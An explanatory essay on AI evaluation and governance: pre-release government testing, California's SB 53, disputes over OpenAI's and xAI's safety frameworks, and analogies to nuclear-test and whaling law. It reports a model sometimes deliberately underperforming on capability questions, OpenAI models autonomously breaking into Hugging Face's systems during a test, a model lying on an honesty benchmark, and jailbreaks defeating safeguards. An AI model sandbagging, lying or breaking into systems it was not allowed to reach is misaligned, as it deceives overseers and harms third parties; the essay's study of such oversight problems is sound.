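A tester can miss abilities that a model's safeguards block. Suppose a tester asks a model 200 questions about making dangerous viruses. The model refuses 120 and answers 60 of the other 80 correctly, so it scores 60 out of 200, or 30%, which is what a casual user would get. If the refused questions were no harder than the rest, a copy without safeguards would get about 150 right, or 75%, and so would someone who got past the safeguards. A tester with ordinary access can only estimate this higher figure by trying to break the safeguards, which takes skill and time.

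Training data matters because a model that has seen the test questions may have memorized the answers. This would make it look more capable than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, and safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that companies could game evaluations by training on the test questions or by choosing which evaluations to use. It also warned of a "bait-and-switch", where a company gives an institute one version of a model to test and builds its products on another.

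An institute doesn't need a special agreement to test a model that is already publicly available. In April 2024, UK AISI tested several such models and found that even basic jailbreaks worked on them. A pre-release agreement gives the developer a chance to fix such faults before the public can exploit them. It may also give the tester deeper access than a customer gets, though the term "pre-deployment access" doesn't by itself imply this.

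### Why companies limit access

According to the Center for AI Safety, some companies told Politico that they feared leaks of intellectual property. The risk of leaks is a strong reason to protect the weights and training data, since a thief who copied the weights would have the whole model. It is a much weaker reason to refuse API access, because the tester would see little more than any paying customer will see a few weeks later. Testers who need the weights could work on the developer's own computers.

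The delay caused by outside testing is a harder problem. If an outside team needs six weeks with the finished model, the release has to wait six weeks, and a competitor may release first. If the developer instead hands over a nearly finished version four weeks before the model is done, the delay falls to two weeks, plus a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final version. Neither the Bletchley statement nor the Seoul text includes this or any other compromise.

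Meta's complaint about foreign rules also has some merit. If ten governments each tested every model for two weeks, one after another, a release would take an extra 20 weeks. Sharing results could avoid this delay, and in the session statement governments said they would plan to share them with other countries where the model would be deployed. But sharing only works if the governments trust each other's tests, and they can't judge those tests without seeing them.

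Companies may also worry about liability, because a government tester's written warning about a flaw could become evidence in a lawsuit if the developer releases the model anyway. A company might reasonably want clear rules about who can use a tester's findings. But liability is a poor reason to avoid the test, because the company probably should have acted on any warning that would embarrass it in court.

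The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks testing is of little use unless the tester can block a release, as drug regulators can. It wants governments to have legal powers to demand models and training data. The institute seems right about access, but it probably underrates testing without a veto, which can still find flaws that a developer is willing to fix. It also suggests that fees or levies on the industry could fund regulation. Developers would then pay for the tests without choosing the tester. Regulation typically costs more than £100 million a year in established safety regimes.

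### Government access in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed memorandums giving the U.S. government's institute access to new models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary. Hersey's *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (September 2025) reported that no rules required developers to share their models for evaluation, and that the two companies were building "cosier relationships" with testing bodies.

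Such relationships guarantee little. Earlier, the British institute had received Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. The European Commission also had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it reached an agreement with the company by 1 June 2026, about two months after the launch, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

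The next day President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told officials to design a voluntary framework for government access to AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified process for measuring their capabilities in cyber operations. Developers "would be able to" give the government access to such a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners.

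The order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so a developer could satisfy the wording by lending its model for one afternoon. The period comes before release to "trusted partners", a group the government helps choose. That release may come some time before release to the public. The order covers testing for hacking ability but not for help with biological weapons. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and nothing requires them to publish any.

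The government's conduct that month made "voluntary" a doubtful description. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that on 12 June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. Two weeks later, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of users the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

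Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that the White House was also pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI and Google already did. Meta had told Politico that it should answer only to American rules, and this request came from the American government. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

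The administration said it had finished the framework by 1 August. The framework's purpose is to test AI models' hacking capabilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the text in September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the framework had, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

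The government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which draws on the official index. The index does list the framework's title, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", and shows that it is dated 31 July and is seven pages long. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

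Officials have a fair case for keeping the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn something from some of the tasks. These reasons don't obviously justify withholding the names of the companies, the length of access or the rules on publishing a summary. Without those facts, a company's statement that "the US government has tested our model" would be nearly impossible to check, and readers could easily mistake a test of hacking ability for a general safety check.

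Government testers may also need independence from politicians. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the connection between the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the White House was raising concerns about the centre's independence. Officials at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Even if such a centre takes no money from developers, politicians can still press it to clear a favoured company's model or delay a rival's.

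The administration has meanwhile turned to private auditors. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety practices. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that it focused on "independent audits" and internal controls. The accord had no deadlines until the White House published a list in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company must "hire an external auditor" by 31 December, but the auditor has no deadline to finish.

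"External" is the weaker word, and "hire" suggests that each company will pay for its own auditor and probably choose it. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31, before the auditor has examined any models.

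## What result triggers a safeguard, and what must be reported

A company that hasn't promised to act on an outside tester's results can learn of a serious problem and change nothing. Developers make that promise in their safety frameworks by setting *thresholds*, levels of ability or risk that they name in advance and link to safeguards. A threshold may fail because its wording is loose or because no test shows whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI ran into both problems in 2026, the first year California held large developers to their own frameworks.

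### How a company's wording becomes law

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds and the safeguards it applies, but the law sets no thresholds of its own. If the state's Attorney General sues a developer for failing to comply with its framework, a judge would have to interpret the developer's own document, and the developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

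As drafted in July 2025, the bill required developers to write, implement and publish a plan, but did not expressly require them to comply with it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). That draft also called for "specific detail" about the developer's testing procedures. The final law adds the duty to comply but never mentions testing procedures. A developer must therefore follow its plan, but has a good deal of freedom to commit to little in it.

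The law also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and a large developer's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exemption for failing to comply with the framework. A company that honestly misreads its own unclear framework might therefore avoid liability for misleading the public but still owe a penalty for not doing what the framework required.

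SB 53 requires a report for each new frontier model, and a system card can serve as this report. A large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments the developer made under its framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow the framework. The developer may change its framework at any time, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

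### The framework's words on GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of two danger levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI's framework includes a table of the risks and safeguards for each danger level. For High cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote that it would require "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means the model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research.

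The risk column describes a model that gets past the technical barriers around it and so damages OpenAI's ability to control every other risk. The description's opening words, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", caused the trouble. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said the company had "recently realized" that the wording of this passage was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal deployment of a High model needed the safeguards. OpenAI had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

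The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, but OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company said that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts agreed. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove this and should in any case have fixed unclear rules before the release.

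Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the documents were ambiguous. He thought OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time. Encode was a sponsor of SB 53, so Calvin had a stake in seeing the law enforced. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was not ambiguous and reported that Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the company's explanation unconvincing.

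### The two readings as conditions

Let H mean that OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity, L that it deploys the model internally on a large scale, and A that the model has long-range autonomy. Let S mean that misalignment safeguards are compulsory. The critics and OpenAI then disagree about one letter:

- Critics: if H and L, then S.
- OpenAI: if H and L and A, then S.

OpenAI had accepted H. It could have disputed L, since the framework never defines "large-scale", but its system card describes monitoring that covers "all internal Codex usage", which suggests fairly large-scale use. So the dispute was about whether the condition included A and, if so, whether A was true.

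OpenAI's reading has some merit. The safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", so each safeguard presumably addresses the risk in the neighbouring column. If that risk arises only with long-range autonomy, a safeguard against it does nothing for a model that lacks this autonomy.

More of the text supports the critics' reading. The safeguards entry already has one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and a drafter who wanted a second could have added it there. Under another table in the framework, OpenAI will require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any category. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity entry adds little to that requirement.

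Harder still for OpenAI to explain is an appendix to the framework that lists several claims a company could establish to meet the misalignment requirement. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", supported by tests of long-range autonomy. This claim makes sense only if the requirement also covers models without that capability, because otherwise no model could meet it by lacking the capability. OpenAI could reply that the appendix is "illustrative" and written for several kinds of risk, but the High cybersecurity entry is the only one in the main table that cites it.

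The appendix also shows that a convincing test finding no autonomy would have been enough for OpenAI under either reading.

| What the tests of autonomy show | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model has it | OpenAI needs other safeguards, such as effective monitoring | The same |
| The model lacks it | The requirement applies, and the test result can satisfy it | No requirement |
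| Nobody can tell | OpenAI needs other safeguards | Unclear, because the framework doesn't say who must prove what |

GPT-5.3-Codex belonged in the last row. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. It also acknowledged that its internal monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report, because the monitoring checked the model's actions only after they happened.

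This reading is disputed, and the critics have the stronger argument. A court might also interpret unclear words against OpenAI because OpenAI alone wrote them, though judges are often reluctant to penalise anyone under a rule that gave no fair warning. That reluctance should help a defendant less when the defendant wrote the rule.

If OpenAI's note only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing to justify. If the note changed the framework, it did so on release day and could hardly excuse internal use before then. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by publishing a revised framework a month earlier. SB 53 would have allowed this even if the revision had dropped the safeguard.

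### Testing for autonomy by proxy

A *proxy test* measures something easier to measure than the ability in question, in the hope that the two are correlated. The proxy test OpenAI named in the system card was TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. Finishing such a task takes some persistence and planning, but it does not show whether a model could run an attack for a week, recover from setbacks and trick a stranger into giving up a password. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes that kind of trickery "when needed".

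OpenAI also had no agreed threshold for autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on the test's second version, up from 64% for its predecessor. Without a threshold, nobody can tell whether 77.3% indicates long-range autonomy or a lack of it.

Other results in the system card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 tries, and the US government's testing centre found it still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the problems in a test of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, a security firm. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its abilities, which is a reason to trust low scores less.

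A proxy test can show that a model is less likely to have an ability without ruling it out. Suppose 30 of 100 hypothetical models have long-range autonomy, and a proxy test flags 60% of the models that have it and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. The test clears 75 models, 12 with the ability and 63 without, so the chance that a cleared model has it is 16%, down from 30%. That result will satisfy a company that asks whether there is evidence of autonomy, but probably not one that asks whether it can exclude autonomy.

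OpenAI applied a stricter standard to hacking than to autonomy. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it "cannot rule out" that level, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached it. For autonomy, it relied on having no evidence yet that the model had the ability. Mowshowitz praised the caution about hacking and argued that OpenAI should have treated autonomy the same way. If he is right, the autonomy condition counted as met, and OpenAI needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the commitment.

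The framework doesn't clearly oblige OpenAI to be consistent here. It has no general rule that an ability counts as present until someone disproves it, and it lists long-range autonomy among "research categories" that still need better measurement. Before the dispute, ailabwatch had complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework's sections on safeguards mostly left out the level of assurance required. The complaint proved justified, because adding "and long-range autonomy" to the table would have settled which condition applied, but not how sure OpenAI had to be that a model failed to meet it.

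### The "Critical" threshold after the July break-in

The autonomy defence became harder to use in July, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The models worked on their own for days, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were now. For a model with that autonomy, both readings of the February wording lead to the same requirement, provided that OpenAI was using it internally on a large scale.

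The break-in also raised the question of whether an OpenAI model had reached "Critical", the higher danger level in the *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" against well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

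Calvin said the unreleased model involved "looks awfully like" it met the definition. Johnston also thought a plain reading favoured this, but told Nolan that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for argument, because the models might not have shown that they could exploit the most severe kinds of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. That objection affects only one of the two routes to meeting the definition. The other requires deciding whether the attack was "novel" and whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target, and the framework defines neither word. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating, but promised a technical report.

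Under its framework, OpenAI must respond to a Critical rating by "halt[ing] further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while a Critical model is still in development, so a written specification should not be enough for work to resume, although the first requirement would allow this if read alone.

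This reading is disputed, and some facts are missing. The people who decide such cases also have a strong reason to find that a model falls below the threshold for a safeguard. In an account of the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, as saying that its rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

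### A numerical threshold at xAI

A numerical threshold would seem to avoid these arguments. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a framework that set one for the risk of losing control of a model. Gallagher says the rule bans deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the honest answer it gives otherwise.

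A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI justified the release by saying the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on a user's computer, as coding models often do.

If the rule covered every model, as Gallagher's description suggests, this was a clear breach. If xAI could fairly limit it to general-purpose chatbots, the case is a dispute about the rule's scope. Critics could at least see the problem because the rule included a number. If xAI had promised only to deploy models that were "acceptably honest", they would have had no score to compare with the promise.

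The threshold is still strange, because MASK tests honesty rather than whether people can control a model. A model could answer every question truthfully and still be hard to shut down, and one that lies readily in a role-play might have no ability to escape control. The choice of 50% also needs a reason, since a model that lies 40% of the time would still be untrustworthy.

A sharp cut-off can separate scores that are practically the same. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the 50% limit. On a test with 1,000 independent questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way from chance alone, so a model that scores 49% could easily have a true rate of 51%. A careful drafter would apply the limit to the upper end of that range, so a model would need to score about 47% or less to pass.

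### Missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company states there that this document, not the Preparedness Framework, is its framework under California's law. It covers four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control.

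The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the new framework committed the company to give each new model a "risk tier" from one to three in every category. The system cards for GPT-5.6, released in July, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, mentioned no tiers.

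OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. The system cards did contain ratings under the older framework. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below High in AI self-improvement.

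The newer framework is worded more loosely than the accusation suggests. OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which lets it put off using them. It sets out no tiers for manipulation and calls most of those for loss of control "exploratory". It promises to document the results of risk assessments and publish details of them at launch, but doesn't clearly promise to publish a tier number. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI has assigned tiers privately.

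The missing numbers are therefore probably a latitude case, but the absence of any assessment of loss of control is more serious. OpenAI says in its framework that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of that risk, and SB 53 lists a model "evading the control" of its developer or user among the routes to catastrophe. If OpenAI made such an assessment for GPT-6 Astra, the law required it to publish a summary by the time it deployed the model. If it made none, it seems to have departed from its framework. OpenAI could defend itself by showing that something it did publish counts as the summary.

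### When one report can replace another

One report can reasonably replace another if a reader can infer from it what the missing report would have contained. OpenAI's ratings under the Preparedness Framework meet this standard for some risks but not others.

| Risk in the newer framework | Closest rating in the Preparedness Framework | Can a reader infer the missing result? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Cybersecurity | Mostly; High and Critical closely match tiers 2 and 3 |
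| Weapons | Biological and chemical | Mostly, but nuclear and radiological risks have no rating |
| Harmful manipulation | None; OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 | No, but the newer framework has no tiers for it either |
| Loss of control | AI self-improvement | Only in part |

Much of the wording of the hacking tiers comes from the older framework, so a reader who knows that GPT-5.6 is rated High can be fairly confident that it belongs in tier 2. The missing tier number is a small omission, but regulators and customers shouldn't have to work it out themselves.

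A self-improvement rating below High doesn't show that a model is under control. That rating measures how much the model speeds up OpenAI's research, whereas the loss-of-control tiers also take account of how independently it works and how well it can deceive people. A model in tier 2 can reliably escape detection across many kinds of evaluation, and it might do so even if it is a mediocre research engineer.

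SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments made under the developer's framework and of their results, but it prescribes no format. OpenAI could therefore argue that tests of deception or sabotage described elsewhere in a system card, as in the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, together amount to that summary. But scattered test scores are not a result if the reader has to guess the overall judgement from them. According to Forlini, the Midas Project claims that the Preparedness Framework contains no loss-of-control assessment. On the published wording, this part of the complaint describes something close to a clear breach, and OpenAI's general statement of confidence did not answer it.

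Google has used an older report to cover a newer product. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that takes longer to reason about hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher recounts that when the Midas Project asked for new evaluations, a spokesperson said that those of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that Google had run further tests that confirmed the model was safe to launch.

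Some of that gain may have come from extra reasoning time rather than a better underlying model, so the comparison may overstate the change. Still, it is hard to call such a jump immaterial. Google may well have run the tests its framework required, but nobody outside the company could verify that from a report on Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher suspects the update was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released with its own model card a week later.

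### Two frameworks, one of them binding

OpenAI's two documents also differ in what they require of the company. The tables in the *Preparedness Framework* attach requirements to each level, including the disputed misalignment safeguards and the halt at Critical. The tier tables in the *Frontier Governance Framework* describe abilities and give examples, but don't tie any safeguard to a tier. Elsewhere, the *Frontier Governance Framework* promises "appropriate" mitigations and bars deployment if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. The February dispute would be hard to repeat under that document because it has no comparable sentence about misalignment safeguards.

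Anthropic did something similar shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher reports that it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher says the compliance framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its central voluntary promise, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

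Companies have an understandable reason for keeping two documents. A research team may want to set ambitious goals, try new tests and revise them often, and it will do less of this if every sentence can lead to a fine. Mowshowitz noticed the same problem in the Codex dispute, where OpenAI risked legal punishment for making good commitments and for admitting that it had not met them. But keeping two documents can leave the most substantive promises with the least legal force.

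SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers everything a developer tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document the statement appears in. If OpenAI announced that it had followed the Preparedness Framework and knew that it had not, the Attorney General could sue over the announcement even if the framework were voluntary.

The fine may be too small to change how companies behave. $1 million is about 0.00014% of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher cites for OpenAI. Mowshowitz wrote that he would not delay a release by even a day to avoid fines of a few million dollars. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so three releases without a required summary could plausibly cost at most $3 million. A public finding that OpenAI had broken the law might hurt it more than the fine.

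### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Neither dispute over OpenAI's frameworks has led to a published ruling. In February the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating the Codex claim. In August it opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and in late September it subpoenaed OpenAI, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

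California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit alleges that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

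The case could produce the first judicial view of what OpenAI's safety statements meant, or it could leave the framework disputes unresolved. A court would not need to decide what "in conjunction with" meant in a table, or whether a cybersecurity rating can substitute for a missing tier, to find that a company created a public nuisance by letting its models attack somebody else's computers.

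## Undefined tests and assessments in other fields

No court has yet ruled on what an AI company's promise to run evaluations requires, but people in other fields have disputed similar words for much longer. Diplomats negotiated a ban on nuclear tests without defining one, and whalers hunted under an exemption for research that was also undefined. English builders could submit an opinion in place of a fire test. A New York law carefully defines an audit but lets employers decide whether they need one.

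### Nuclear test explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Under Article I, as quoted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), each country promises never to set off "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but the treaty doesn't define "explosion". The words "any other nuclear explosion" cover explosions for peaceful engineering, so a country can't pass off a bomb test as one. China tried to keep the right to conduct peaceful explosions for much of the negotiations.

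American negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) decided at the outset that defining a nuclear explosion was unnecessary and "probably would be problematic", according to an official American analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*. One problem was that plutonium releases nuclear energy through natural decay, so a ban on every such release would ban plutonium itself. Dorsey (2010), in *The CTBT and Zero Yield*, calculates that 8 kilograms of plutonium gives off about 17 watts this way, which in five minutes comes to more energy than a gram of TNT releases. Any limit above zero would have approved the tests below it, and the governments could not agree on one. The United States favoured a few pounds of TNT, France and Russia wanted more, and China argued for several hundred tons.

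The United States then pressed for a ban that permitted no yield. In October 1995 President Clinton announced that Russia had also agreed to seek a "zero yield" treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Status of Negotiations*. The negotiators agreed on a meaning but kept it out of the treaty's text. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) explains that they agreed the treaty prohibits any "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction".

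In a chain reaction, splitting atoms release neutrons that split other atoms. Suppose 100 splits cause only 95 more, those 95 cause about 90, and so on. The reaction is subcritical and dies out after about 2,000 splits. If 100 splits cause 105 more, the reaction is supercritical, and after 100 rounds it is about 130 times as large as when it started. The physical boundary between subcritical and supercritical reactions is therefore sharp, though the treaty doesn't mention it. Countries may still run subcritical experiments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2024), the United States had conducted 34 since 1992.

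The agreed meaning has not ended all argument about the word. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, objected that the State Department had to rely on old quotations from diplomats and leaders to show what the treaty bans. Dorsey, who worked at an American weapons laboratory, told a conference in 2010 that "hydro-nuclear" yields above zero were "at least tacitly accepted". Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, use the same term for supercritical experiments, which they say would violate the treaty, but Dorsey may have had smaller experiments in mind. The U.S. State Department (2019) judged other countries' promises not to test "as interpreted in accordance with the U.S. 'zero-yield' standard", which leaves open whether those countries had interpreted them the same way. But Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, says in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026)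 that all five of the main nuclear powers now share the American reading.

The most serious accusation of 2026 did not depend on how a nuclear test is defined. In February Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. In the same speech, which appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he also accused China of preparing tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". He said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", which means setting off a device in a large underground chamber to muffle the shock. China called the claims "outright lies".

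The treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. It can identify a nuclear explosion only of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Both events were far smaller, so the network's operators could not say what caused them. The charge against Russia is vaguer. NIPP (2025), an American security think tank, quotes a 2020 State Department finding that Russian experiments had created nuclear yield. The department added that it did not know how many supercritical experiments, "if any", Russia had conducted in 2019.

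The Chinese case is unverifiable, and a definition in the treaty would not change that, because nobody argues that a blast of several hundred tons is permissible today. An on-site inspection might have helped, at least soon after the event. But the treaty allows inspections only once it enters into force, and nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it first have not done so. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised such an inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview with the head of the monitoring organisation.

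Until then, signatories must still respect the treaty's object and purpose, as campaigners wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). But Christopher Yeaw, another American official, indicated that Washington would no longer keep to strict zero yield, according to RFE/RL. Kimball said in September, however, that the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing. Rusten and Kimball both want the nuclear powers to allow radiation detectors at their test sites, a version of a 2023 proposal by the head of the American nuclear weapons agency. The detectors could show whether a chain reaction had sustained itself, which would let rivals check compliance with the unwritten definition.

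The parallel with AI is weak in one respect, because the treaty bans testing while AI commitments require it. A country that wants more freedom therefore needs a narrow reading of "explosion", while a developer that wants to do less needs a broad reading of "assess". Treaty violations are also easier to notice from a distance than a skipped AI test, which produces no signal. A seismic station in Kazakhstan picked up the disputed event in China.

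### Scientific whaling

Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets a government permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", subject to whatever conditions it "thinks fit". The convention's other rules don't apply to those whales, and it doesn't define "scientific research".

In 1982 the convention's members adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986 and began a research programme called JARPA the next season. Japanese crews killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales under JARPA over 18 years. Its successor, JARPA II, began in 2005 with yearly targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks, and no end date. The convention also allowed Japan to sell the meat. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010, arguing that JARPA II was not for purposes of scientific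 research.

Australia in effect asked the judges for a definition, relying on one of its expert witnesses for four features of genuine research: achievable objectives that matter for conservation, appropriate methods, peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the judges replied that these largely described what one expert regarded as well-conceived research. They did not accept that the treaty's words meant this and declined to offer their own definition. They still accepted that JARPA II's activities were, broadly speaking, scientific research.

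Japan lost because of how the court interpreted the words "for purposes of". The court held that the purpose of the killing "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". It asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and closely examined how many whales were killed. Japan's crews killed 853 minke whales in the first season, about 450 in several later ones, 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13. They killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks.

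The court held the low catches against Japan, which never revised its targets yet said it could get meaningful results from far fewer whales. This suggested that the targets were larger than the research required. By Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin whales and humpbacks were too small to answer the questions in its plan. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, and neither concerned the programme's objectives. The court also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by relying more on methods such as biopsies. The judges voted twelve to four to order Japan to revoke the permits.

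The court found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit its research plan for review with the information that the convention requires. A developer could similarly meet a law's reporting requirements even if the tests it reported on made little sense.

*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* complained of an "extraneous and undefined standard of review". Yusuf had a point, since "reasonable" is at least as vague as "research". The standard still worked because Japan had given the judges a detailed plan and years of catch figures to compare with it. Many scientists welcomed the ruling, and *The ICJ Whaling Case* cites an article in *Science* that called the court's approach a model for separating science from other agendas in complicated disputes.

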